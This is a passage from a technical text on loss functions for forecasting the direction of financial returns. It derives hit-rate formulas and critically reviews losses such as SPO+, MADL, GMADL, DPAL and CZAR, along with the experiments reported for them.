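The losses discussed so far train a model on directions and use the size of a move only as a weight, if at all. Many forecasters instead predict the return itself. They choose the model with the lowest average squared error, (return − forecast)², and call "up" when the forecast is positive. Squared error is then a surrogate for the 0-1 loss, with the numerical forecast as the score. (The squared margin loss is different because it ignores the size of the return.) If forecasts and returns are roughly normal, this method gives the best directional calls available, but it can mislead when it is used to rank models or when returns are skewed.

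### The call that squared error favours

Squared error favours a forecast equal to the conditional mean return, μ, whose sign is also the best call under the size-weighted 0-1 loss. A forecast with the wrong sign is at least |μ| away from the mean, so its expected squared error is at least μ² above the minimum, while the wrong call adds |μ| to the expected size-weighted loss. Averaging over all cases, as for the logistic loss, gives

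excess size-weighted 0-1 risk ≤ √(excess squared error).

In the two-outcome example, μ is −0.2%. A forecast of zero has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 1² + 0.4 × 2² = 2.20, and a forecast of −0.2% has 2.16. The difference is 0.04, and its square root, 0.2, equals the extra expected size-weighted loss from calling "up" instead of "down".

Under the plain 0-1 loss, squared error gives the best directional call when the mean and the median are on the same side of zero, as they are for any symmetric distribution. This holds only if the model can reproduce the mean. If it can't, a different guarantee applies under normality.

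### From correlation to hit rate

Suppose that the forecast and the return both average zero and are jointly normal, which means that any weighted sum of the two is normal. Let r be their correlation. Dividing each by its standard deviation changes no signs, and then

return = r × forecast + √(1 − r²) × noise,

where the noise is standard normal and independent of the forecast. Now plot the forecast on the horizontal axis and the noise on the vertical axis. The cloud of points is equally dense in every direction from the origin, so the probability of landing in a wedge is the wedge's angle divided by 2π. The forecast changes sign at the vertical axis, and the return changes sign at another line through the origin. The call is wrong in the two opposite wedges between these lines, each with an angle of arccos(r). The probability of a wrong call is therefore arccos(r)/π, and

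hit rate = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For a correlation of 0.1, arcsin(0.1) is 0.1002, so the hit rate is 0.5 + 0.1002/π, or 53.2%.

| Correlation | Variance explained (r²) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 51.6% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53.2% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56.4% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 66.7% |

The hit rate always rises with the correlation, so the forecast with the highest correlation also makes the most correct calls. Least squares finds that forecast if the model is free to rescale its output, because at the best scale the mean squared error is (1 − r²) times the variance of the return. Under joint normality, an ordinary regression of returns on the predictors therefore gives the linear rule with the best hit rate in large samples, and neither an exact search nor a sigmoid loss can improve on it.

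Least squares also uses the size of each move, which a logit model ignores. Whether this helps depends on the tails of the distribution. In *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026) treat a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom as typical of daily share returns and one with 3 as a stress test. Both resemble the normal distribution but produce more extreme values. The values in the table come from the height of each distribution at its centre, assuming a weak signal and a normally distributed forecast.

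| Noise in the returns | Hit rate at a correlation of 0.1 | Days a logit needs for each day least squares needs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.2% | 1.57 |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 53.9% | 1.04 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 55.0% | 0.62 |

With normal noise, a logit needs 57% more data than least squares to estimate the coefficients equally well. With typical daily returns the two methods are about equal, and with heavier tails the logit is better because least squares gives too much weight to a few very large moves.

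### Forecasts that change direction less often

The arcsine formula is central to Smooth Sign Accuracy, a framework Wildi (2026) developed in *Sign Accuracy, Mean-Squared Error and the Rate of Zero Crossings* for forecasters who also care how often their calls change. A trader pays trading costs at each change, and an economist who announces a recession one month and a recovery the next will soon lose credibility.

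The method chooses weights on past observations to maximise the correlation between the forecast and its target, while holding the forecast's correlation with its own previous value at a chosen level, ρ. The wedge argument also works for a forecast and its previous value. Their signs differ with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so the average time between sign changes is

π / arccos(ρ).

Wildi calls the average time between a forecast's sign changes its holding time. When the forecast's lag-one autocorrelation ρ is 0.97, the holding time is 12.8 periods. Under normality, minimising squared error, maximising correlation with the target and maximising the hit rate all give the same forecast, apart from its scale, for any given holding time. Without a constraint on the holding time, this is the ordinary least-squares forecast. With the constraint, the least-squares weights are passed through a filter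 with one adjustable parameter, which is the only number that requires a numerical search. Wildi also proves that, under mild conditions, no other linear forecast with the same correlation with the target changes sign less often than this filtered forecast.

Wildi's main example is the Hodrick–Prescott trend, which economists use to separate lasting movements in series such as GDP from temporary ones. The trend at any date depends partly on later data, so estimating it at the time requires a forecast. The figures below are theoretical values for random, uncorrelated input.

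| | Least squares | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the trend | 0.733 | 0.717 |
| Right signs | 76.2% | 75.4% |
| Periods between sign changes | 8.1 | 12.8 |

Over 100 periods, the smoothed forecast makes about 4.5 fewer changes and 0.8 fewer right calls. This is worthwhile if a change costs more than about a sixth of what a right call gains over a wrong one. These hit rates are far higher than anyone could expect for daily returns, because the trend is partly an average of data the forecaster has already seen.

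The gain in smoothness can be much larger. Wildi estimated the trend in US industrial production and counted how often each estimate switched between rising and falling. The least-squares estimate switched every 2.3 months on average. The smoothed estimate switched every 25.8 months, but its mean squared error was 54% higher. It still beat the standard one-sided Hodrick–Prescott filter on both measures, since that filter switched every 18.2 months and had about twice the error of least squares. However, the 25.8-month average comes from only a handful of switches. *Zero Crossings on the Accuracy-Smoothness Frontier* (Wildi, 2026) develops the theory for series like this one, whose level drifts without returning to a fixed average.

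Wildi argues that the formulas should still hold when the data aren't normal, because a forecast that averages many past observations is close to normal. Tests on economic series and simulations with t-distributed noise support this for holding times. *The Accuracy Smoothness Dilemma in Prediction* (2026), which extends the method to several series, repeats the claim. But the hit rate depends on the target as well as the forecast, while the holding time depends only on the forecast. A single day's return is not an average of many observations, so the argument is weaker for daily calls than for trends.

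### Why a useful forecast can have an R² near zero

Forecasters often report squared error as an out-of-sample R². This is one minus the ratio of the forecast's mean squared error to that of an always-zero forecast, measured on data not used in training. Under joint normality, even an R² of 1% corresponds to a hit rate of 53.2%.

Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, derives an even smaller R² for the same hit rate. The derivation assumes that each call is right with the same probability, p, whatever the size of the move, and that the size is a predictable volatility times a random shock whose average size never changes. If the expected size of the move is m, the best forecast in the direction of the call is p × m − (1 − p) × m, or (2p − 1) × m. The errors of the best forecast are uncorrelated with the forecast itself, so R² equals the average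 squared forecast divided by the average squared return:

R² = κ × (2p − 1)².

Here κ is the average of m² divided by the average squared return. It is 2/π, or 0.64, for normal shocks and lower for heavier tails. Zhang estimates it at 0.55 for the S&P 500, using data that go back to 1789, and at 0.48 for the Dow Jones index since 1896. With κ at 0.55, a forecaster who is right 55% of the time can expect an R² of only 0.55%.

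Zhang checked the formula by combining real returns from the last fifth of each series with artificial calls of known accuracy. When Zhang set the size of the forecasts by least squares, R² followed the curve. When the forecasts were as large as typical returns, R² was often negative even though most calls were right. R² rose above the curve when Zhang made the forecasts three times as large on days with right calls as on days with wrong ones, which no real forecaster could do. Zhang generated the artificial calls independently of the size of the returns, so the check confirms the algebra but gives little evidence that real forecasts meet the assumption.

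Zhang's formula understates the R² of jointly normal forecasts. At a hit rate of 53.2%, the formula with normal shocks gives an R² of 0.26%, about a quarter of the 1% that a jointly normal forecast reaches. A jointly normal forecast is larger on some days than on others, and its calls are more often right before large moves, so it reduces squared error more. In a revised version, *A Nontrivial Upper Bound on the Out-of-Sample R2 in Return Forecasting*, Zhang (2026) presents a quadratic function of the hit rate as an upper limit on R² and finds that common models stay below it. The limit can't apply to every forecast, because a jointly normal forecast with a hit rate of 53.2% exceeds the 0.41% that the quadratic gives even with κ at 1, its highest possible value.

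An R² this small is hard to distinguish from zero. If returns are normally distributed with constant volatility, a perfectly scaled forecast with a 53.2% chance of getting the direction right each day would still have a negative R² in about one year in three. Its hit rate would fall below 50% in only about one year in six.

There is some evidence that forecasts with a negative R² can be valuable. In *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, Guo and Wachter (2026) buy or short the stock market according to the level of a predictor, without forecasting the size of the return. Their predictors typically have a negative out-of-sample R², but the portfolios earned significantly more on average than their market exposure explains. For the same reason, *The Quarter-Hour Effect* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency futures, evaluates forecasts of size and direction separately.

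However, squared error can't create a signal that isn't in the data. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) tested nine neural network designs, all trained on squared error, on cryptocurrencies, exchange rates and share indices. The average hit rate across 54 combinations of model, market and horizon was 50.08%. This result doesn't show whether the loss was the problem or past prices contained no useful information about direction.

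### How a forecast of zero can win

Ranking models by squared error can favour a forecast that makes no calls at all. Pfeffer and colleagues show this with returns that are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast of the form

forecast = ρ × return + n × noise,

where ρ now measures the strength of the signal and n the amount of noise. The correlation between forecast and return is ρ/√(ρ² + n²), so the arcsine formula becomes

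hit rate = 1/2 + arctan(ρ/n)/π.

With ρ = 0.1 and n = 0.5, the hit rate is 56.3%, which most traders would consider good. The forecast's mean squared error is (1 − 0.1)² + 0.5² = 1.06. Forecasting zero every day has a mean squared error of 1, so it ranks higher on that measure.

The two forecasts tie when (1 − ρ)² + n² = 1, which gives ρ = 1 − √(1 − n²). The breakeven hit rate is then 1/2 + arctan(ρ/n)/π, which simplifies to 1/2 + arcsin(n)/(2π). For n = 0.5, ρ is 0.134 and the breakeven hit rate is 58.3%.

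| Noise, relative to the spread of returns | Hit rate needed to match a zero forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.6% |
| 0.25 | 54.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% |
| 0.75 | 63.5% |
| 1 | 75.0% |

When n is above 1, the noise alone adds more squared error than the zero forecast has in total, so no hit rate is high enough to beat the zero forecast. Switching to absolute error doesn't help. The forecast errors in this model are normal with a mean of zero, so any loss that depends only on the size of the error, and rises with it, is lower on average for the forecast whose errors have the smaller spread. Pfeffer and colleagues prove that all such losses share the same breakeven hit rate.

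### Rescaling the forecast

The forecast with a hit rate of 56.3% has a higher mean squared error than the zero forecast only because it is too large. Multiplying it by 0.385 lowers its error from 1.06 to 0.96, below that of the zero forecast, without changing any of its directional calls. More generally, a forecast that is positively correlated with returns has a lower error than the zero forecast as long as it is less than twice the size that minimizes its error. This forecast is 2.6 times that size.

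The spread of a well-scaled forecast is r times the spread of the returns, so with a correlation of 0.1 the forecasts should vary only a tenth as much as the returns do. Before ranking models by squared error, a forecaster can regress past returns on each model's past forecasts and use the fitted slope to rescale the new ones. Comparing models by correlation or hit rate avoids the scaling problem. Pfeffer and colleagues recommend reporting the ratio of the forecasts' spread to the returns' spread next to any ranking based on a loss.

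Shrinking forecasts towards zero does not by itself destroy the directional signal. If training makes every forecast ten times smaller, the directional calls stay the same, and small forecasts are correct when the signal is weak. The CZAR loss was designed to prevent this shrinkage, on the argument that squared error harms training by shrinking forecasts and so destroying the directional signal.

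Shrinkage can change directional calls when it pulls forecasts towards a value other than zero. Suppose the average return is +0.05% and today's predictors lower the forecast by 0.08 percentage points, to −0.03%. If a penalty halves the coefficients, the predictors lower the forecast by only 0.04 points, to +0.01%, and the call switches from "down" to "up". A stronger penalty, or stopping training early, can remove the predictors' influence entirely, so that the model calls "up" every day. A forecaster can detect this by checking how often the model's calls differ from the more common direction.

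### Skewed returns

When returns are skewed, a lower squared error need not mean a higher hit rate, even if the model is perfect. In the two-outcome example, the forecast of −0.2% gives the call "down", which is right only 40% of the time, yet its R² is positive, at 0.04/2.20, or 1.8%. Zhang's formula fails here because the call is right before every 2% move and wrong before every 1% move. Minimizing absolute error instead gives the median, +1%, and the call "up". *Quantile Predictions for Equity Premium using Penalized Quantile Regression* (2025) also reports that median forecasts have a particular advantage in predicting whether shares will return more than the safe interest rate.

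Milder skewness also matters when signals are weak. Suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% and a skewness of −0.5, so large falls tend to be bigger than large rises. By a standard approximation, the median is about 0.08 percentage points above the mean. If the correlation between forecasts and returns is 0.1, the forecasts have a standard deviation of only 0.1%, so about 30% of them lie between −0.08% and zero. On those days the forecast is negative although a rise is more likely than a fall, and calling "down" lowers the hit rate over the whole sample by about one percentage point.

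If the skewness is stable, the forecaster can keep squared error for training and move only the cutoff, calling "up" whenever the forecast is above −0.08%. The forecaster can estimate the best cutoff by running the threshold search from the six-day example on past forecasts. If the skewness changes with conditions, a single cutoff isn't enough, and a model of the median or a logit is safer. A trader who weights calls by the size of the move should leave the cutoff at zero.

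## Losses for forecasts stated as returns or prices

Least squares estimates the mean return, whose sign is the call a trader wants, but its formula doesn't refer to direction. Several newer losses take a forecast of the return, f, and penalise it more when its sign is wrong. Most are meant to approximate the size-weighted 0-1 loss, though some fail to. In the table, r is the realised return, "size" is its absolute value, and the margin m is f times the true direction. Returns are in percent, except for GMADL, where 1% is 0.01. Under the size-weighted target, the right call in the two-outcome example is "down".

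| Loss | Value on one day | Best forecast in the two-outcome example | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted logistic | size × ln(1 + e^(−m)) | −0.29 (a score) | down |
| SPO+ ("smart predict, then optimise") | 2 × max(0, size − 2m) | +0.5% | up |
| MADL (mean absolute directional loss) | −size if right, +size if wrong | any negative number | down |
| GMADL (generalised MADL), a = 1,000, b = 1 | −size × [1/(1 + e^(−a × r × f)) − 1/2] | −13% | down |
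| Directional term of DPAL (direction- and price-aware adaptation loss) | max(0, −r × f) | 0 | none |
| CZAR (composite zero-agnostic return), α = 1 | two-part formula, below | +0.07% | up |
| CZAR, α = 0.01 | the same | −2% | down |

### Weighting the logistic loss by the size of the move

The simplest option is to keep the logistic loss and multiply each day's value by the size of that day's move. Most logit software accepts such weights. In the two-outcome example, a score of s has an expected loss of

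0.6 × 1 × ln(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.4 × 2 × ln(1 + e^s).

Setting the derivative to zero gives e^s = 0.6/0.8, so the best score is ln 0.75, or −0.29, and the call is "down".

The expected upward and downward movements, 0.6 and 0.8, are the probability of each direction times its average size. Their difference is the mean return, so the best score always has the sign of the mean. This works for any calibrated surrogate, because the weights replace the probability of a rise with the upward share of expected movement, here 0.6/1.4, or 43%. The software will report this share as the probability of a rise, although the true probability is 60%, so a forecaster who also needs probabilities should fit a second logit without weights.

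The earlier bound for the logistic loss carries over as well:

excess size-weighted 0-1 risk ≤ √(2 × average size × excess weighted logistic risk).

In the example, a score of zero has an excess weighted logistic loss of 0.0143. The right side is then √(2 × 1.4 × 0.0143) = 0.200, which almost equals the increase in expected size-weighted loss from calling "up".

When signals are weak, the weighted logit behaves much like least squares. Near a score of zero, the slope of the weighted loss is −r/2 + |r|s/4, while the slope of half the squared error is −r + f. Both slopes include the return, so a 10% crash affects the coefficients about as much under either loss. Weighting therefore removes the plain logit's advantage when returns have heavy tails. If the noise has constant variance, the two methods need about the same number of days to estimate the coefficients equally well. They differ more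 when volatility is predictable. The best weighted score is roughly twice the mean return divided by the average size of the move, so for a given mean return it is closer to zero on days when the predictors indicate large moves in either direction.

A forecaster might cap the weights so that one crash can't dominate the fit, but a cap changes the target. In the example, any cap below 1.5% changes the forecast to "up", because the two weighted probabilities are equal at 1.5% (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1).

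### SPO+ and the trader's bet

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, judge a forecast by the decision made from it, such as a delivery route chosen from predicted travel times. Their SPO loss is how much worse that decision turns out than the best decision in hindsight. Suppose a trader can bet any amount between −1 (short) and +1 (long) and earns the bet times the return. The trader bets the full amount in the forecast direction, and the best bet in hindsight earns the size of the move. The SPO loss is therefore zero when the forecast direction is right and twice the size of the move when it is wrong, which is twice the size-weighted 0-1 loss.

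Since this loss is a staircase, Elmachtoub and Grigas derive a convex upper bound, SPO+. For an actual cost c and a predicted cost ĉ, it is the sum of three terms:

- the largest value of (c − 2ĉ) × w over all allowed decisions w
- 2ĉ times the best decision in hindsight
- minus the lowest cost in hindsight.

For the trader, the cost of a full long bet is −r and its predicted cost is −f. The first term is the largest value of (2f − r) × w for w between −1 and 1, which is |2f − r|. The best bet in hindsight is the true direction, so the second term is −2m. The lowest cost in hindsight is minus the size, so the third term adds the size. Multiplying 2f − r by the true direction doesn't change its absolute value, so |2f − r| = |2m − size| and the total is

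|2m − size| − 2m + size = 2 × max(0, size − 2m).

This is a hinge loss that is zero when the forecast has the right sign and is at least half as large as the move. If every return is +1 or −1, it differs from the ordinary hinge loss only in the scale of the forecast and the loss.

In the two-outcome example, the expected loss for forecasts between −1% and +0.5% is

0.6 × 2 × (1 − 2f) + 0.4 × 2 × (2 + 2f) = 2.8 − 0.8f.

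The SPO+ loss falls until f reaches +0.5% and rises after that, so the call is "up", which loses money. This happens because a move twice as large makes the hinge twice as high but also twice as wide. The slope at a forecast of zero is therefore the same for every size of move, and only the probabilities matter there. For a single bet, SPO+ thus approximates the plain 0-1 loss, although it is derived from a size-weighted loss. A size-weighted hinge, size × max(0, 1 − m), has its kink at the same margin every day and gives the call "down".

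The two-outcome example doesn't contradict Elmachtoub and Grigas's proof that the mean return minimises expected SPO+ loss, because the proof assumes that the distribution of returns is continuous and symmetric about its mean, and the example's distribution is neither. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) bounds the excess decision loss in terms of the excess SPO+ loss. According to *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (Gupta and Huang, 2024), the resulting guarantee is that the excess decision loss shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) under similar symmetry assumptions, if the model can reproduce the true mean.

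The case for SPO+ is strongest when the model's form is wrong. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017), an early version of the work, includes an example with 20 observations and a choice between two roads. Making that choice amounts to a directional forecast of the difference in the roads' costs. Straight lines fitted by least squares follow the curved cost data closely but cross in the wrong place, which leads to the wrong choice over a range of conditions. The lines that minimise SPO+ do not resemble the data but lead to the right choice in all 20 cases. In the published experiments on routes and investment portfolios, the advantage of SPO+ over standard methods generally grew as the model's form became more wrong.

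Gupta and Huang are less impressed. In their simulations with a model of the wrong form, SPO+ still fell short of the best available rule as the sample grew. Their own loss, for a single bet, is

(|f − h × r| − |f|) / h,

where h is a small positive number. It equals the size of the move for a wrong call and falls in a straight line to minus the size as the forecast grows in the right direction, so it is a ramp loss. They prove that, with a suitable h, its exact minimiser approaches the best rule that the model can express, whether or not the model's form is right. In the two-outcome example, the expected loss is lowest, at −0.2, for any forecast of −2h or below, and the call is "down". But it is also flat, at +0.2, for any forecast above h. Gradient descent from a small positive forecast stops there, so the forecaster has to restart from several points, as with the sigmoid. Gupta and Huang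 also cite a result by Hu, Kallus and Mao that favours least squares when the model can reproduce the mean. In that case, the calls from least squares approach the best possible faster than those from minimising the decision loss directly.

### Trading profit as a loss: MADL and GMADL

*Mean Absolute Directional Loss as a New Loss Function* (Michańków, Sakowski and Ślepaczuk, 2023) uses the trader's loss, −sign(r × f) × size. This is the "trading return" loss that Lee lists, so it is a sound measure for comparing finished models. In training, however, it has the same problem as the 0-1 loss, because its gradient is zero for almost every forecast.

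They nevertheless used it to train a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The network forecast daily returns on Bitcoin and on a crude oil fund, and the strategy bought when the forecast was positive and sold short when it was negative. They tuned the network's settings with either MADL or absolute error and trained it with either one, retraining as they moved through 4,107 days of Bitcoin data and 3,901 days of oil data. The table shows compound annual returns.

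| Tuned on / trained on | Bitcoin | Crude oil fund |
|---|---|---|
| MADL / MADL | 109.9% | 5.3% |
| MADL / absolute error | 99.9% | −22.7% |
| Absolute error / absolute error | 44.3% | −17.0% |
| Absolute error / MADL | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Buying and holding | 91.3% | −10.6% |

Using MADL for both steps gave the best result on both assets. But training on MADL with the other settings earned only 4.1% a year on Bitcoin, so the settings seem to matter at least as much as the loss. The 99.9% in the second row is nearly a buy-and-hold result, because that strategy traded only four times. If the software used MADL's true gradient, only the penalty on large weights could have changed the network's weights during training, and the returns would have had no effect. The tuned learning rate was 2.15 for MADL and 0.0015 for absolute error, which also suggests that training was not working normally. The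 experiment is better evidence for choosing models by their trading profit than for training on it.

Michańków, Sakowski and Ślepaczuk (2024), in *Generalized Mean Absolute Directional Loss as a Solution to Overfitting*, replace the sign with a sigmoid:

GMADL = −[1/(1 + e^(−a × r × f)) − 1/2] × size^b.

The parameter a sets how steep the curve is near zero, and b sets how much extra weight large moves get. They illustrate the loss with a = 1,000, which looks steep. But take a return of 0.01 and a forecast of 0.001, which are ordinary values for daily data. Then a × r × f is only 0.01, the sigmoid is 0.5025, and the bracket is 0.0025 out of a possible 0.5. The curve is practically a straight line in this range, and with b = 1 the loss is about

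−250 × r × f × size.

Doubling a forecast that has the right sign therefore doubles the reward, so training favours large forecasts. In the two-outcome example, the loss is lowest at a forecast of −13%, although the return is never below −2%. The size of the move also counts twice, through r and through the weight, so a 2% move counts four times as much as a 1% move. This can change the sign of the forecast. If the probabilities in the example were 0.7 and 0.3, the mean would be +0.1% and the median +1%, so forecasting either would give "up". GMADL with these settings would be lowest at a forecast of about −9%, because 0.3 × 2² is more than 0.7 × 1².

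Setting b to 0 removes the double weighting in this nearly straight range, since the loss is then proportional to −r × f and pushes the forecast towards the sign of the mean. Larger values of a make the loss behave more like MADL but, as usual, lose more of the gradient. The effect of a also depends on the units. Stating returns and forecasts in percent multiplies their product by 10,000, so the same a = 1,000 gives a curve so steep that most days have almost no gradient.

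The 2024 paper states that GMADL outperforms squared error across several types of neural network, but it gives no figures and defers its empirical comparison to a second version.

### Penalties for the wrong sign

Other losses add a penalty to an ordinary error measure when the forecast and the outcome have opposite signs. If a share rises 1%, forecasts of 3% and −1% have the same squared error, but only the second gets the direction wrong. *DPAL* (Lian, Wang and Deng, 2026) adds such a penalty for models that keep adjusting to new data after deployment. Its directional term is max(0, −r × f), where r is the actual return and f is the forecast. The term is zero when the signs match and equals the product of the two magnitudes when they differ.

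A forecast of zero never incurs this penalty. In the two-outcome example, the penalty's expected value is 0.8 × f for positive forecasts and 0.6 × |f| for negative ones, so on its own it is smallest at zero and doesn't favor either direction. Adding it to squared error with a weight of λ moves the best forecast from −0.2% to (−0.2 + 0.3λ)% until λ reaches 2/3, and from there upwards the best forecast is exactly zero. The penalty shrinks the forecast but never pushes it past zero.

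The full DPAL loss adds a third term, which compares the price path implied by the forecasts with the actual path over the first 15 or 30 days. Lian and colleagues give the directional term a weight of 100,000. This large weight partly offsets a difference in units, because they compute squared error on standardised returns and the penalty on returns in decimals. Converted to the units of the two-outcome example, the weight is still about 22, more than 30 times the weight needed to shrink the forecast to zero. For daily returns with weak signals, the directional term is therefore likely to flatten most forecasts towards zero.

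The test results fit this explanation. Lian and colleagues applied DPAL to eight sets of financial series, five forecasting models, three horizons of 60 to 120 trading days and two existing methods of adaptation. They measured the squared error of the reconstructed price path, and DPAL reduced it in most of the 240 cases. For seven large US technology companies, one model and method had these errors at 60 days:

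| Loss used for adaptation | Error in the price path |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.617 |
| Squared error | 1.137 |
| Directional term alone | 0.691 |
| Price term alone | 1.012 |
| All three terms | 0.547 |

Compounding 60 noisy forecasts can produce a price path far from the actual one, so forecasts close to zero would do well on this measure even with no skill in predicting direction. Raising the directional weight another hundredfold changed the median error by less than 0.2%, which would be expected if the forecasts had already shrunk about as far toward zero as they could. Lian and colleagues also found lower errors in the returns themselves in 470 of 480 comparisons, but the differences were often around 1%. These measures show that the forecasts came closer to the outcomes in size, but not whether more of them predicted the right direction.

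Serafin and Weron (2024), in *Loss functions in regression models*, add almost the same penalty to absolute error:

|r − f| + max(0, −3 × r × f).

Here r is the difference between the next day's electricity prices at two hours, after allowing for energy lost in a battery. The 3 is an arbitrary choice. In the two-outcome example, absolute error alone gives a forecast of +1%, and the penalty reduces it to zero. If returns are in decimals, the penalty is too small to move the best forecast from +1%, so a forecaster should standardise the data before using this loss.

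Their application is a battery that charges at the cheaper hour and discharges at the more expensive one, at most once a day. The strategy trades only if the predicted profit exceeds a threshold, which they varied from €40 to €100. They assumed that running the battery costs €100 per cycle. They refitted a regression every day on the previous 1,092 days of German prices and tested it from 2021 to 2024. The competing losses were squared error, absolute error, a percentage error and the pinball loss, which is used to forecast a chosen quantile.

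In 2023 and 2024, models trained on the directional loss or on the pinball loss for low quantiles earned the highest total profits. In 2022, when prices soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the model trained on squared error did. Trading was barely profitable in 2021 and 2023, even for the best models. The directional loss was more consistent on profit per trade and on the Sharpe ratio, which is average profit divided by its standard deviation. When Serafin and Weron assumed that the battery cost nothing to run, the models that traded most often earned the most, and the directional loss no longer had an advantage.

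Caution seems to explain these results better than skill at predicting direction. The penalty shrinks doubtful forecasts, so fewer of them exceed the trading threshold, and the directional model was among those that traded least. The pinball loss for low quantiles has no directional term, but it also lowers the forecasts and did about as well. Some thresholds were also too low. In 2021, several models beat a trader with perfect foresight on profit per trade, because a €50 threshold let that trader accept a guaranteed €55 gain on a trade that cost €100. A model that wrongly predicted a €49 gain skipped the trade and avoided the loss.

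### CZAR and the Bitcoin experiment

Pfeffer and colleagues designed CZAR to stop a forecast of zero from beating noisy forecasts with real directional skill, the problem behind their breakeven formula. A loss with a fixed asymmetry, such as the pinball loss, favours forecasts that are too high, or too low, on every day. CZAR's asymmetry instead follows the direction of the actual return. Let z and q be the actual and forecast returns divided by recent volatility, let d be the distance between them, and let k = 1/(1 + β × |z|), which is 1 for a return of zero and shrinks as the move grows. The loss is

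- (1 − k) × d + (α/2) × d² if the forecast has the wrong sign or falls short of the actual return
- k × (α/2) × d² if it has the right sign but overshoots.

The parameter α sets the strength of the squared term, and Pfeffer and colleagues give a formula for β in terms of α. At α = 1, β is 31.2. If the actual return is 2 standard deviations, a forecast of 1 has a loss of 1.48 and a forecast of 3 has a loss of 0.008. The loss barely penalizes overshooting, so the forecasts tend to be too large.

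CZAR is convex in the forecast because its slope never decreases. The slope rises steadily with the forecast on each side of the actual return, and jumps up by 1 − k at the actual return. CZAR has no kink or step at a forecast of zero, so a forecast that just misses the right sign has a loss only slightly higher than one that just gets it right.

The target that CZAR approximates depends on α. When α is 1, k is close to zero for all but the smallest moves, so the linear part has nearly the same slope on most days and pulls the forecast towards the more likely direction. When α is 0.01, β is only 0.32, and 1 − k grows roughly in proportion to moderate moves, which brings the loss closer to the size-weighted target. In the two-outcome example, with returns divided by their standard deviation of 1.47%, the best forecast is +0.07% at α = 1 and −2% at α = 0.01, so tuning α can reverse the predicted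 direction.

When comparing models, Pfeffer and colleagues add a floor that raises the loss on days when the actual return is close to zero. They average the logarithms of the daily losses, so without the floor a forecast of zero would benefit greatly from its tiny losses on those days. The floor doesn't depend on the forecast, so it doesn't affect the training gradient.

Experiments compared CZAR with absolute and squared error on Bitcoin returns over 15 minutes and one hour. All the models used LightGBM, which builds a forecast from many small decision trees. Each model trained on 20,000 periods, with the last 2,000 of those reserved for tuning, and was tested on the next 2,000. CZAR was run with six fixed values of α and one tuned value. Moves of more than one standard deviation counted as large.

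| Horizon and loss | Hit rate, all periods | Hit rate, large moves | Annualised Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, absolute error | 51.0% | 47.3% | −4.97 |
| 15 minutes, squared error | 51.4% | 49.9% | 0.96 |
| 15 minutes, CZAR, all seven versions | 51.3–53.1% | 50.1–56.1% | −0.95 to 7.09 |
| 15 minutes, CZAR, tuned | 52.4% | 56.1% | 7.09 |
| 1 hour, absolute error | 51.8% | 47.3% | −1.09 |
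| 1 hour, squared error | 51.7% | 48.5% | 1.29 |
| 1 hour, CZAR, all seven versions | 51.2–52.6% | 52.0–55.0% | 2.38 to 5.96 |
| 1 hour, CZAR, tuned | 51.9% | 52.0% | 3.00 |

The overall hit rates have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so most of them are indistinguishable from the baselines. On large moves the standard error is about 2 points, but every version of CZAR beat both baselines at both horizons. That consistency is encouraging, although the results are not independent because all seven versions used the same data. The Sharpe ratios are much weaker evidence because they exclude trading costs and come from test periods of about 21 and 83 days. By the standard approximation, an annualised Sharpe ratio measured over 21 days has a standard error of about 4.

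The gain also depended on how Pfeffer and colleagues selected the models. They repeated the 15-minute experiment with the same training losses but used the logarithm of absolute error to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. The spread of CZAR's forecasts fell from about a quarter of the spread of returns to about a tenth, and the hit rate on large moves fell back to about 50%. Shrinking a forecast doesn't change its sign, so the lower hit rate must come from the different settings and stopping times. A forecaster who trains on a special loss but selects models using the software's default error measure may lose the gain.

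This sensitivity also makes the comparison with the baselines less convincing. Pfeffer and colleagues selected each model on the average logarithm of its own loss. The logarithm of squared error is twice the logarithm of absolute error, so both baselines had in effect the same selection rule, which rewards forecasts that come extremely close to the outcome on some days. Since the most common returns are near zero, the rule favours forecasts near zero. The experiment therefore doesn't compare CZAR with squared error as most forecasters use it. It also omits a size-weighted logit, the simplest loss with the same aim.

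### A large reported gain on stock indices

*Improving Forecasting Accuracy of Stock Market Indices Utilizing Attention-Based LSTM Networks* (2025) reports the largest gains in hit rate. It uses 33 years of data on the S&P 500, the Dow Jones and the NASDAQ Composite to compare new asymmetric losses for training an LSTM with squared error, absolute error and earlier asymmetric losses. The reported hit rate with the new losses is 3.4 to 6.1 percentage points higher than with squared or absolute error, and 2.0 to 4.5 points higher than with the earlier asymmetric losses.

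The study also reports an F1 score of up to 0.74, against 0.63 to 0.68 for existing methods. The F1 score combines the share of "up" calls that were right with the share of rises that the model called. A high F1 score is easy to get when the index rises on most days. If it rises on 54% of days, calling "up" every day scores 0.70, which beats the existing methods in the comparison.

The new models also predicted more than 62% of falls correctly, which a model that always predicted a rise could not do. If a single model had both this figure and the F1 score of 0.74, its hit rate would be about 70% on an index that rises on 54% of days. By the arcsine formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.6 between forecasts and returns. A correlation that high is hard to believe if the forecasts are for the next day, and a forecaster should check whether future information has leaked into the predictors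 before crediting the loss function with the result.

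## Two tests on company revenue surprises

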